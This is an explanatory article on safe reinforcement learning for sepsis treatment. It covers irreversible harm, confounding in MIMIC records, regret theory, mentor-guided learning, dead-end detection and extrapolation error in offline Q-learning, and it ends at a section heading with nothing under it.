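# Safe policy learning in medicine when patient outcomes cannot be undone

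## Treatment as a sequence of decisions that cannot be replayed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives rules for making a series of decisions from the results of past decisions. In theory it suits medicine well, because doctors usually treat a patient, look at the response and treat again. Its best-known medical use is in the intensive care of sepsis, which Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, define as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. They report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, and many survivors have new or worse physical, cognitive and mental health problems.

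A 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kilograms arrives in intensive care in septic shock, a form of sepsis in which blood pressure is low and too little blood reaches the organs. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or at least 2.1 litres for her. If her blood pressure stays low, she should also get a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the first choice, and the dose should keep her mean arterial pressure near 65 mm Hg.

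If a patient still has poor blood flow after the first fluid, the guideline accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, based on low-certainty evidence. The review *Sepsis* (2026) reports that two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive fluid and the comparison strategy. Only about half of patients respond to fluid, and too much can cause injury, while norepinephrine, a vasopressor, can disturb heart rhythm and deprive tissue of blood, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026). Every few hours, clinicians therefore have to decide again whether to give more fluid, more vasopressor, both or neither.

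### Sepsis care in the terms of reinforcement learning

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe the usual way of turning sepsis treatment into a problem for an algorithm. Researchers divide each patient's stay into steps, most often of four hours. The *state* describes the patient at one step. Sun and Tang build it from 38 recorded features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, using a neural network to condense the patient's history up to that point into a short list of numbers. The *action* is the treatment given during a step. It combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.

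| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Sun and Tang award 100 points if the patient survives to discharge or to the end of the recorded period, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state, and the *behaviour policy* is the way clinicians treated the patients in the data. A *trajectory* is one patient's recorded sequence of states, treatments and outcome.

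In Sun and Tang's data, a trajectory lasts at most 80 hours, or 20 steps of four hours. With 25 choices at each step, there are 25²⁰ possible courses of treatment, about 9 × 10²⁷, and no set of records could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The problem becomes manageable if the state contains everything that affects what happens next, because an algorithm can then learn one step at a time and pool all the patients who passed through a similar state. That condition is hard to meet. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Medical world models* that clinical observations are partial measurements of a patient, not the state itself.

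What the algorithm tries to learn is the *Q-value*: the expected total future reward of giving a certain treatment in a certain state and following a given policy afterwards. In symbols, for state s, action a and policy π,

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Sun and Tang set γ to 0.99 for learning and to 1 for evaluation. With γ at 1 and their survival reward, the Q-value has a plain meaning: 80 points stand for an 80 percent chance of survival. Most algorithms exploit the fact that Q-values at neighbouring steps must agree with one another:

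Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of Q^π(s′, π(s′)) over the possible next states s′)

With accurate Q-values, choosing a treatment is easy because the best one has the highest value. But Q-values are hard to estimate accurately because each depends on the values of later states. An error in the value of a rare state in which the patient is desperately ill therefore also affects the values of ordinary decisions made many hours earlier.

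The reward also has to be chosen carefully. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* that tolerability, ease of compliance, cost and quality of life matter as well as survival. If the reward is based on survival alone, a patient who goes home well scores the same as one who goes home on permanent dialysis. Other rewards can also encourage poor decisions. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that rewarding short hospital stays can favour discharging people too early.

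### Three senses of "cannot be undone"

The dialysis patient has suffered permanent harm, the most obvious sense in which a treatment decision cannot be undone. Death is the extreme case, but losing a kidney or a limb also counts. Harm can become inevitable before it becomes visible. Researchers use the term *dead end* for a state from which a bad final outcome follows whatever anyone does next.

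Other decisions do no lasting damage, but their effects persist into the next decision. Two litres of fluid given at eight in the morning are still in the body at noon, when the next decision is due. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how clinicians reason about sepsis, explains that doctors may later have to remove the fluid with diuretics to keep it from injuring the organs. The noon decision therefore concerns a patient whom the morning's treatment has already changed. A method that judges each choice by its immediate effect on blood pressure will miss these later effects, which is much of the reason for using reinforcement learning here.

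The missing counterfactual is a separate problem because it concerns what can be known, not what happens to the body. Y(fluid) is the outcome our patient would have with more fluid, and Y(vasopressor) is her outcome with more vasopressor. Her doctor picks one treatment, so the outcome under the other is never observed. Even if the treatment is harmless and she recovers completely, nobody can tell whether she would have recovered as well, or sooner, on the alternative. A chess program can return to the same position and try another move, but a hospital can only learn from other patients, who resemble her to varying degrees. Comparing groups of them gives an average effect, which doesn't show what the effect would be for her.

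### Why trial and error stops at the bedside

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on being able to start again. An algorithm that learns by interaction starts without information about which actions are good, tries them, and adjusts its Q-values to the results. It must also *explore*, meaning that it sometimes takes an action other than the one with the highest current Q-value. Otherwise, it would never retry an action that once did badly by chance. In a game, exploration uses only computing time, and a program can lose millions of times while learning to play well.

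A simple example shows how many patients may be harmed in finding out which treatment is better. Suppose that in one state 80 percent of patients survive with treatment A and 75 percent with treatment B. Telling the two apart by the usual statistical standards (5 percent false positives, 80 percent power) takes about 1,100 patients on each treatment. Roughly 500 of the 2,200 would die, about 55 of them because they received B. This would settle only one comparison in one state, while the sepsis problem offers 25 actions in every state.

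Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, write that such exploration would expose patients to risks that could not be justified outside a formal trial. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024), in *EpiCare*, liken it to enrolling a patient in a clinical trial without consent. Similarly, US law requires federally funded research on people to have ethics board review and, with narrow exceptions, the informed consent of participants, which a patient in septic shock is often unable to give.

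Frommeyer and colleagues point out that doctors experiment too, because even experienced ones meet unfamiliar illnesses and have to try things out. But a doctor who does this picks what seems best for the current patient, whereas an exploring algorithm sometimes picks a treatment that scores worse for that patient so that later patients may benefit. This conflict between current and later patients largely disappears when experts do not know which option is better, as with fluid after the first litres, and researchers can then randomise with consent and oversight. Some trials are adaptive and shift the odds towards the better-performing treatment as results come in. Ethics and law do, however, rule out the free search that reinforcement learning would otherwise perform, in which any of 25 treatments might go to any patient.

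Nobody may deploy a policy until someone has tested its safety, but the only direct test is to deploy it. Hargrave and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Researchers commonly respond by using *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from a fixed set of past records without trying anything on new patients. They usually test the policy on past records too. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their policy in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator, while the other 45 relied on historical data alone. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, a 2026 paper on cautious sepsis policies, is typical. It reports how often the policy agrees with clinicians, along with measures of its quality and safety, and explains that its developers do not test on live patients.

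### Confounding by indication

Learning from records is a compromise largely because doctors do not choose treatments at random. Their choices depend on how ill the patient is. The standard cautionary example comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

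Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often because they usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have sent these patients home, withdrawing the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers could have fixed the asthma error but had no way to find similar errors in a model they could not read. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk because pregnant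 women also received more aggressive care. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project, the asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and they suspected the same cause.

*Confounding* is a false appearance of treatment effect, caused by a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. When that factor is the medical reason for giving the treatment, epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. It can make a good sepsis drug look deadly, just as it made a dangerous condition look safe in the asthma case. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill, and a drug lowers everyone's risk of death by a fifth. Doctors give it mostly to the severely ill patients.

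| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 of 50 (8%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All | 164 of 450 (36%) | 95 of 550 (17%) |

The drug helps in both severity groups, yet overall the treated patients die at twice the rate of the untreated. An analyst who has severity on record can compare patients of similar severity and recover the drug's true effect. If severity is missing, the analyst has only the overall rates in the bottom row, and ten times as many patients would only make the wrong answer more precise. Real records fall somewhere between these two cases. According to Zhao, the core problem of learning from acute care is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures incompletely. For example, a nurse's remark that a patient "looks grey" may change the dose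 but never be entered in the database.

### The MIMIC records

That database is very often MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* (2025), a scoping review of clinical research on open intensive-care data, found that researchers used MIMIC more than any other source and that sepsis was among the most common subjects. Much of the sepsis work uses MIMIC-III, which records vital signs, medications, laboratory results, fluid balance, staff notes and survival (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It includes deaths up to a year after a patient's last discharge.

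All of these patients were treated at one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The curators deliberately left the data uncleaned and warn that it reflects the idiosyncrasies of routine practice. A policy learned from MIMIC therefore partly reflects how this hospital treats patients and keeps records.

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) draws 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died, from the 46,520 people in MIMIC-III. Any evidence about fatal mistakes in that cohort has to come from those 1,881 trajectories, which are spread over 25 treatments and many different patient states. This is why *support* matters, meaning the states and treatments that the records contain often enough to learn from. Much of the field shares a set-up as well as data. The four-hour steps and the 25 actions go back to the AI Clinician, the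 sepsis policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence resolves the circular dependence between deployment and testing, so researchers use several. Zhao orders them from checks on whether the problem is faithful to clinical reality, to estimates from records, to studies in live care and monitoring after launch. In Zhao's view, a policy needs more evidence when its actions are more immediate and harder to reverse. On this account, good results on past records are an early finding that helps researchers discard poor policies and decide which ones to test in a trial.

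Theorems provide the most certain evidence, but they are the furthest removed from actual patients. A proof can establish how many mistakes a learner must make, or how far a cautious estimate can stray, only under assumptions that may not hold in an intensive care unit. *Off-policy evaluation* uses real patient records produced under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. Its estimates are subject to confounding in those records, and they are least reliable where the new policy differs most from what the clinicians did. Reanalysing a published policy with other data or other time steps can expose an error, but a policy that passes this check may still be no better than ordinary care. In a simulator, researchers can reset the patient, which is impossible in real care, and count the deaths under a different treatment, but the results are only as good as the simulated physiology.

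Experiments with clinicians test how they respond to an algorithm's advice. A doctor who accepts some recommendations and overrides others is following a joint policy, so an estimate for the algorithm alone does not apply. Hospitals can also run a system in *shadow mode*, where it processes live or recent patient data but its advice does not affect care. This can uncover broken data feeds and strange recommendations, but it cannot show whether following the advice would have helped anyone. Researchers need trials on patients to find that out. Randomisation makes the treatment patients receive independent of how ill they are, including any part of their illness that nobody recorded, but the result is an average for patients in the participating hospitals. Reports from systems in clinical use cover rare failures and slow changes that a trial is too small or too short to detect, but they usually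 lack a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise.

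## Theory of learning when a mistake is permanent

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it earns than a good policy followed from the start. If the good policy would earn 100 points and the learner earns 70, the regret is 30. Some regret is unavoidable, so the usual aim is *sublinear* regret. This means the total may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If total regret is √T, the average loss per step is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

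Nearly all guarantees of this kind assume that the learner can make up for any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some theorems assume that the learner starts over after every episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious form compares the learner with a good policy only from the state the learner has reached. By that measure, a doctor who has caused a fatal bleed incurs no further regret, because no later choice makes any difference.

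### A trap that looks like an opportunity

Without such an assumption, there are tiny problems that no algorithm can reliably solve. In an example Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

A medical variant adds a standard treatment that earns half a point a day for T days. Nobody has tried the new treatment. It either cures the patient, who then earns one point a day (world A), or kills the patient, who then earns nothing (world B). Suppose the learner first gives the new treatment on day t.

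- In world A it loses ½(t − 1) points by waiting for the cure.
- In world B it loses ½(T − t + 1) points because the patient dies on day t.

The two losses add up to T/2 whatever t is. The sum is the same for a learner that never tries the new treatment, which loses T/2 in world A and nothing in world B. Both worlds produce identical data until the learner tries the treatment, so it cannot wait in one world and act early in the other. Its regret is therefore at least T/4 in at least one world, an average loss of at least a quarter of a point per day however large T is. Better statistics would not help, because the only informative experiment may kill the patient. Any useful guarantee requires information from elsewhere, such as a known way to reverse the harm, an adviser or the records of other patients.

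*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar result, the "mean trap", for programs that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. If the model predicts only the average result of each action, the planner can fail to distinguish an environment that contains an irreversible outcome from one that doesn't. It then acts the same way in both and loses time in at least one. For example, such a planner cannot distinguish a drug that raises every patient's blood pressure by 10 points from one that raises it by 15 in nine patients out of ten and lowers it by 35 in the tenth, because both drugs have the same average effect.

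### How small risks add up

A treatment with a 2 percent risk of death per dose may look acceptable for a single dose, but the risk grows to about 18 percent over ten doses (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33 percent over the 20 steps of a full-length sepsis trajectory. To keep the total risk over ten doses at 2 percent, the risk of each dose would have to be about 0.2 percent.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The learner's objective is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe.

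Sublinear regret is too weak a target when mistakes are permanent. If a learner runs a 1/√T risk of catastrophe at each of T steps, its average risk goes to zero as T grows. But when T is 10,000, the learner faces a 1 percent risk 10,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows.

In some settings, regret can still be used to limit harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit on a learned policy's excess harm from a limit on its total regret. The harm limit is tightest when the best treatment is clearly better than the others, and looser when treatments are nearly tied, as liberal and restrictive fluid seem to be on average.

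### Exploring only where return is possible

One formal answer is to let the learner explore only states it can return from. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from the idea of an *ergodic* environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. Few physical systems are ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own.

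Their alternative is to choose a home state and a safety level δ, such as 0.98. Somebody may recall the learner at an unpredictable moment, and a second policy, the return policy, then tries to bring it home. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if

average chance of reaching home from the state at recall ≥ δ

where the average covers chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how its environment works. The same return policy has to serve for every version of the environment that the learner considers possible. It isn't enough to know that some way back exists. If one of two antidotes will save a poisoned patient and there is time to give only one, the doctor needs to know which.

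Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy, with a penalty for uncertain transitions. It then picks the most informative exploration policy that keeps a cautious estimate of the chance of return above δ. The method is safe if the learner's starting beliefs are right, but it may rule out some harmless exploration.

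One experiment tested the safe algorithm on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. The safe algorithm reduced it by 7,680 units with a safety requirement of δ = 0.98, and by 35,975 with a looser requirement of δ = 0.70. Caution helped the rover learn more, but too much of it slowed learning. Applying the 0.98 requirement only to average predictions worked as badly as having no safety requirement, which is the weakness the mean trap theorem describes.

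Later methods grow a safe region outwards from a starting set. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a guarantee similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's at a lower computing cost, for environments without chance events. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the learner may enter a new state s if a state s′ that it already knows to be safe satisfies

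(cautious lower estimate of safety at s′) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ h

Here h is the lowest acceptable safety score and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change between neighbouring states. In an invented example, the score is blood pressure, h is 65, the lower estimate at the current dose is 71, and pressure changes by at most 2 points per unit of drug. The learner may then change the dose by up to 3 units. If L is correct and the starting set is safe, every step stays safe with a probability that the user sets in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead has the learner fall back on a policy already known to be safe whenever its model is too uncertain.

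These methods are all hard to transfer to intensive care. A patient in septic shock is already in danger on arrival, so there is no safe home state to return to, and the illness progresses while the learner gathers information. Nobody knows a reliable value of L for the human body, where a small change in dose can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. Clinicians could use standard care as the fallback policy, but it is only relatively safe, since almost one in ten patients in the MIMIC-III sepsis cohort died under it. Even a δ of 0.98, which is conservative for a rover, would allow two patients in a hundred to reach a state from which they could not recover.

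### Asking a mentor

Asking someone who knows lets the learner find out about a dangerous action without trying it. In the 2024 model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the learner sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

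The learner also has to apply the mentor's advice to cases that it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one input remains nearly as good for a similar input:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and π is the mentor's policy. The left side is the difference in payoff between taking the right action for x and reusing the mentor's action from a similar case x′. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike.

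Similarity alone does not make the problem solvable. The 2024 paper proves that, in the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking the mentor falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets the right action in each independently, so advice about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions, an L of 1, and a learner that asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of them. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

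The positive result therefore needs a further assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules simple enough for standard methods to learn. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. At each step it picks a rule according to these weights. It takes the action the rule suggests only if the mentor chose that action in a similar enough earlier case, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. Learning the rules limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how serious each mistake can be.

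With n numbers describing each input, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The first expression goes to zero as T grows, and the second grows more slowly than T. The 2025 paper extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when actions permanently change what happens next. The learner and the mentor start from the same state and follow their own paths, so a learner that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to a mentor who avoided it. Regret and the number of questions both remain sublinear. According to Plaut and colleagues, this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

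The dependence on n makes these guarantees very weak for a patient. With one number per input, halving the 2024 regret bound takes about eight times as many steps. With the 38 features that Sun and Tang use for sepsis, it takes 2⁷⁷ times as many, or about 1.5 × 10²³. These are worst-case limits, and a real learner might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues say that the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are and a full observation of the state, which no monitor or blood test can provide. They suggest that a set of past records could reduce the number of questions, since their learner starts with none.

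Both results also measure success against the mentor, so an intensive care learner could meet the guarantee while losing about as many patients as its clinicians do. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Kosoy in which the learner can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. It also requires a finite number of states and of possible environments. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether, but hospitals have to treat sepsis even though their doctors sometimes lose patients.

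### When nobody is there to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain. At each step the learner either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The existing policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

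In this model, a learner that always acts on its first step, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret from that step alone if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and only where the evidence so far has not shown that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

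When the learner abstains, it does not observe what would have happened if it had acted. If every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because there are no inputs on which the learner can safely start acting. The model also requires inaction to be harmless. In the sepsis problem, giving no fluid and no vasopressor is one of the 25 treatments, and it may be the most dangerous one for a patient in shock.

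### Dead ends and the security condition

The methods so far try to keep a learner safe while it explores. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, instead use past records to identify which treatments to avoid. This is easier than finding the best treatment, because records can contain enough evidence against a treatment even when the best alternative is unknown.

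Their *security condition* limits how often a policy may choose a treatment that leads to a dead end, a state in which death is certain whatever treatments follow. If treatment a in state s leads to a dead end or to immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, the policy should choose a treatment with an 80 percent chance of such an outcome no more than 20 percent of the time.

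Nobody can apply the condition directly, because nobody has a list of dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues get around this with a separate value function for bad endings. It gives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 1. A trajectory that ends in death then scores −1 however long it lasts, and one that ends in recovery scores 0. Its Q-value under the best possible later care, written Q_D, is therefore minus the lowest achievable probability of death. That probability has three parts:

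−Q_D(s, a) = P + F + M

P is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end, F is the chance of immediate death, and M is the chance that the patient escapes both for now but dies later despite the best care. M cannot be negative. So if P + F is at least λ, −Q_D is also at least λ, and 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ. A policy therefore meets the security condition for every λ if it obeys one rule:

probability of choosing a in s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

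Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end in 50 percent of cases, immediate death in 10 percent and a survivable state in 40 percent. If a quarter of the patients in the survivable state die despite the best care, −Q_D is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The rule then allows the policy to choose the treatment at most 30 percent of the time, which is stricter than the 40 percent the security condition allows.

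The condition is only a minimum standard, since it would still let a policy use this treatment three times in ten when a harmless alternative was available. Inside a dead end every cap is zero and no policy can satisfy the condition, so it is useful only before the patient reaches one. The proof of the condition also requires the true Q_D, or an estimate that errs towards *pessimism*, the cautious scoring of uncertain treatments. Neural networks tend to overestimate values, which makes treatments look safer than they are and causes the method to miss dead ends.

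### Dead ends in the records of septic patients

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the MIMIC-III sepsis cohort. They trained one neural network to estimate Q_D and another to estimate the best achievable chance of recovery, and tested both on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They gave a treatment a red flag when the first network estimated a risk of death above 25 percent and the second estimated a chance of recovery below 75 percent. They gave a patient's state a red flag when the median estimates across all 25 treatments crossed the same thresholds.

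| Hours before the end of the record | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and became more common as death approached, but four hours before death, 78 percent of the patients who died still had no red flag on their state. Because far more patients survive than die, even a low rate of false alarms among survivors produces many of them. If about one patient in ten dies, roughly a third of the treatments flagged at 24 hours were given to people who survived. The researchers chose the thresholds after looking at the test patients' values, so the error rates would probably be worse on new patients.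 They did not try the method at another hospital.

They also examined 151 patients around the time of their first flag, either red or a more sensitive yellow. Those who later died and those who survived had looked much alike until then. Estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply, and the networks rated other treatments as safer than the ones given. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead ends. Confounding by indication would produce the same pattern, since doctors raise doses when they see a patient getting worse. Of the 151 patients, 77 survived, so a first flag does not mark a dead end.

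A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), replaces the average estimate with one based on the worst part of the range of possible outcomes. It uses 6,188 sepsis trajectories, about 13.5 percent of which end in death, and compares the two methods across 100 threshold settings rather than one, which shows more of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Both methods still learn from recorded death as the outcome.

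A state is a dead end if every treatment sequence that could follow it ends in death. A patient's record contains only one of those sequences, so a recorded death cannot prove that an earlier state was a dead end. Even many deaths from the same state leave open the possibility that an untried treatment would have worked. One survivor, however, is enough to show that the state was not a dead end. Small samples also leave uncertainty about the treatments that doctors did try. If ten similar patients received the same care and all died, the true survival rate could still be as high as 26 percent (the one-sided 95 percent confidence bound).

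Fatemi and colleagues define "death" in this study as the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive. This point may come hours or days before biological death, and the definition covers cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. The researchers read the clinical notes of several patients who died as confirming that dead ends exist. In one case, the family was discussing a move to comfort care while the patient was still on a ventilator. Such notes show that people expected the patient to die, but they don't show that nothing could have helped. If doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients who look a certain way, nearly all of those patients will die, and an algorithm will learn that their condition is hopeless. If a hospital then withdrew treatment from patients the algorithm flagged, it would produce more records that appear to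 confirm the flags. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method in isolation to exclude patients from treatment, and write that even a red flag should not be read as a true dead end.

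## Learning cautiously from past patients' records

The dead-end method needs pessimistic estimates because neural networks tend to overestimate values. The same weakness affects any attempt to learn a whole treatment policy from past records. The standard algorithm, *Q-learning*, repeatedly moves its estimate for each recorded treatment towards a target:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all treatments a′)

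Here r is the reward and s′ is the patient's next state. The maximum causes trouble because it selects the treatment with the highest *estimated* value, and that estimate may be highest because it is wrong rather than because the treatment is good.

### How rare treatments mislead the algorithm

Suppose that in one patient state, 1,000 patients received treatment A and 700 survived, while four received treatment B and all four survived. Q-learning estimates a survival rate of 70 percent for A and 100 percent for B, so it chooses B. But if B's true survival rate were 60 percent, there would be a 13 percent chance that all four patients survived. If there were 24 such treatments, each given to four patients, the chance that all four survived on at least one of them would be 96 percent, and Q-learning would choose that treatment over A.

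Most treatments are rare in most patient states. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from the MIMIC-III records. Of its 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, only 2,238, about one in eight, appear more than 20 times in the records.

Each update also passes the error back in time. Suppose the state with treatments A and B occurs at noon, and their true survival rates are 70 and 60 percent. At eight in the morning, the choice is between treatments C and D. Half of the patients who get C are in this state by noon, and the other half are in a state where the best treatment saves 80 percent. Q-learning therefore estimates that C saves ½ × 100 + ½ × 80 = 90 percent, and ranks it above D, whose correct value is 78 percent. But a hospital that followed the learned policy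 would give B at noon, so C would save only ½ × 60 + ½ × 80 = 70 percent. The algorithm makes the wrong choice in the morning because of four lucky patients at noon. Thousands of records of treatment C would not help, because the error comes from a later state.

Neural networks make this worse by assigning values to treatments that nobody received in a given state. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values given to combinations of state and action that are missing from the data. They trace it to missing data, to poor estimates of what happens next when there are few examples, and to training that concentrates on actions common in the data instead of those the new policy prefers. A learner that can act tends to correct the error by trying the overrated action and getting a worse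 result than predicted, but fixed records contain no such result to correct the estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated one-legged robot. One learner controlled the robot for a million steps, while a second used the same algorithm and data but never controlled the robot. The second did much worse in every trial. A learner trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and failed to learn the task.

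*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. A standard Q-learning network agreed with the doctors at 1.5 percent of visits. When blood sugar was above target, it recommended stronger treatment 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for the doctors. Disagreement alone doesn't prove the advice wrong, but the network also broke a rule against starting one class of drug in patients with poor kidney function about 12 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the doctors.

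### A cautious lower estimate

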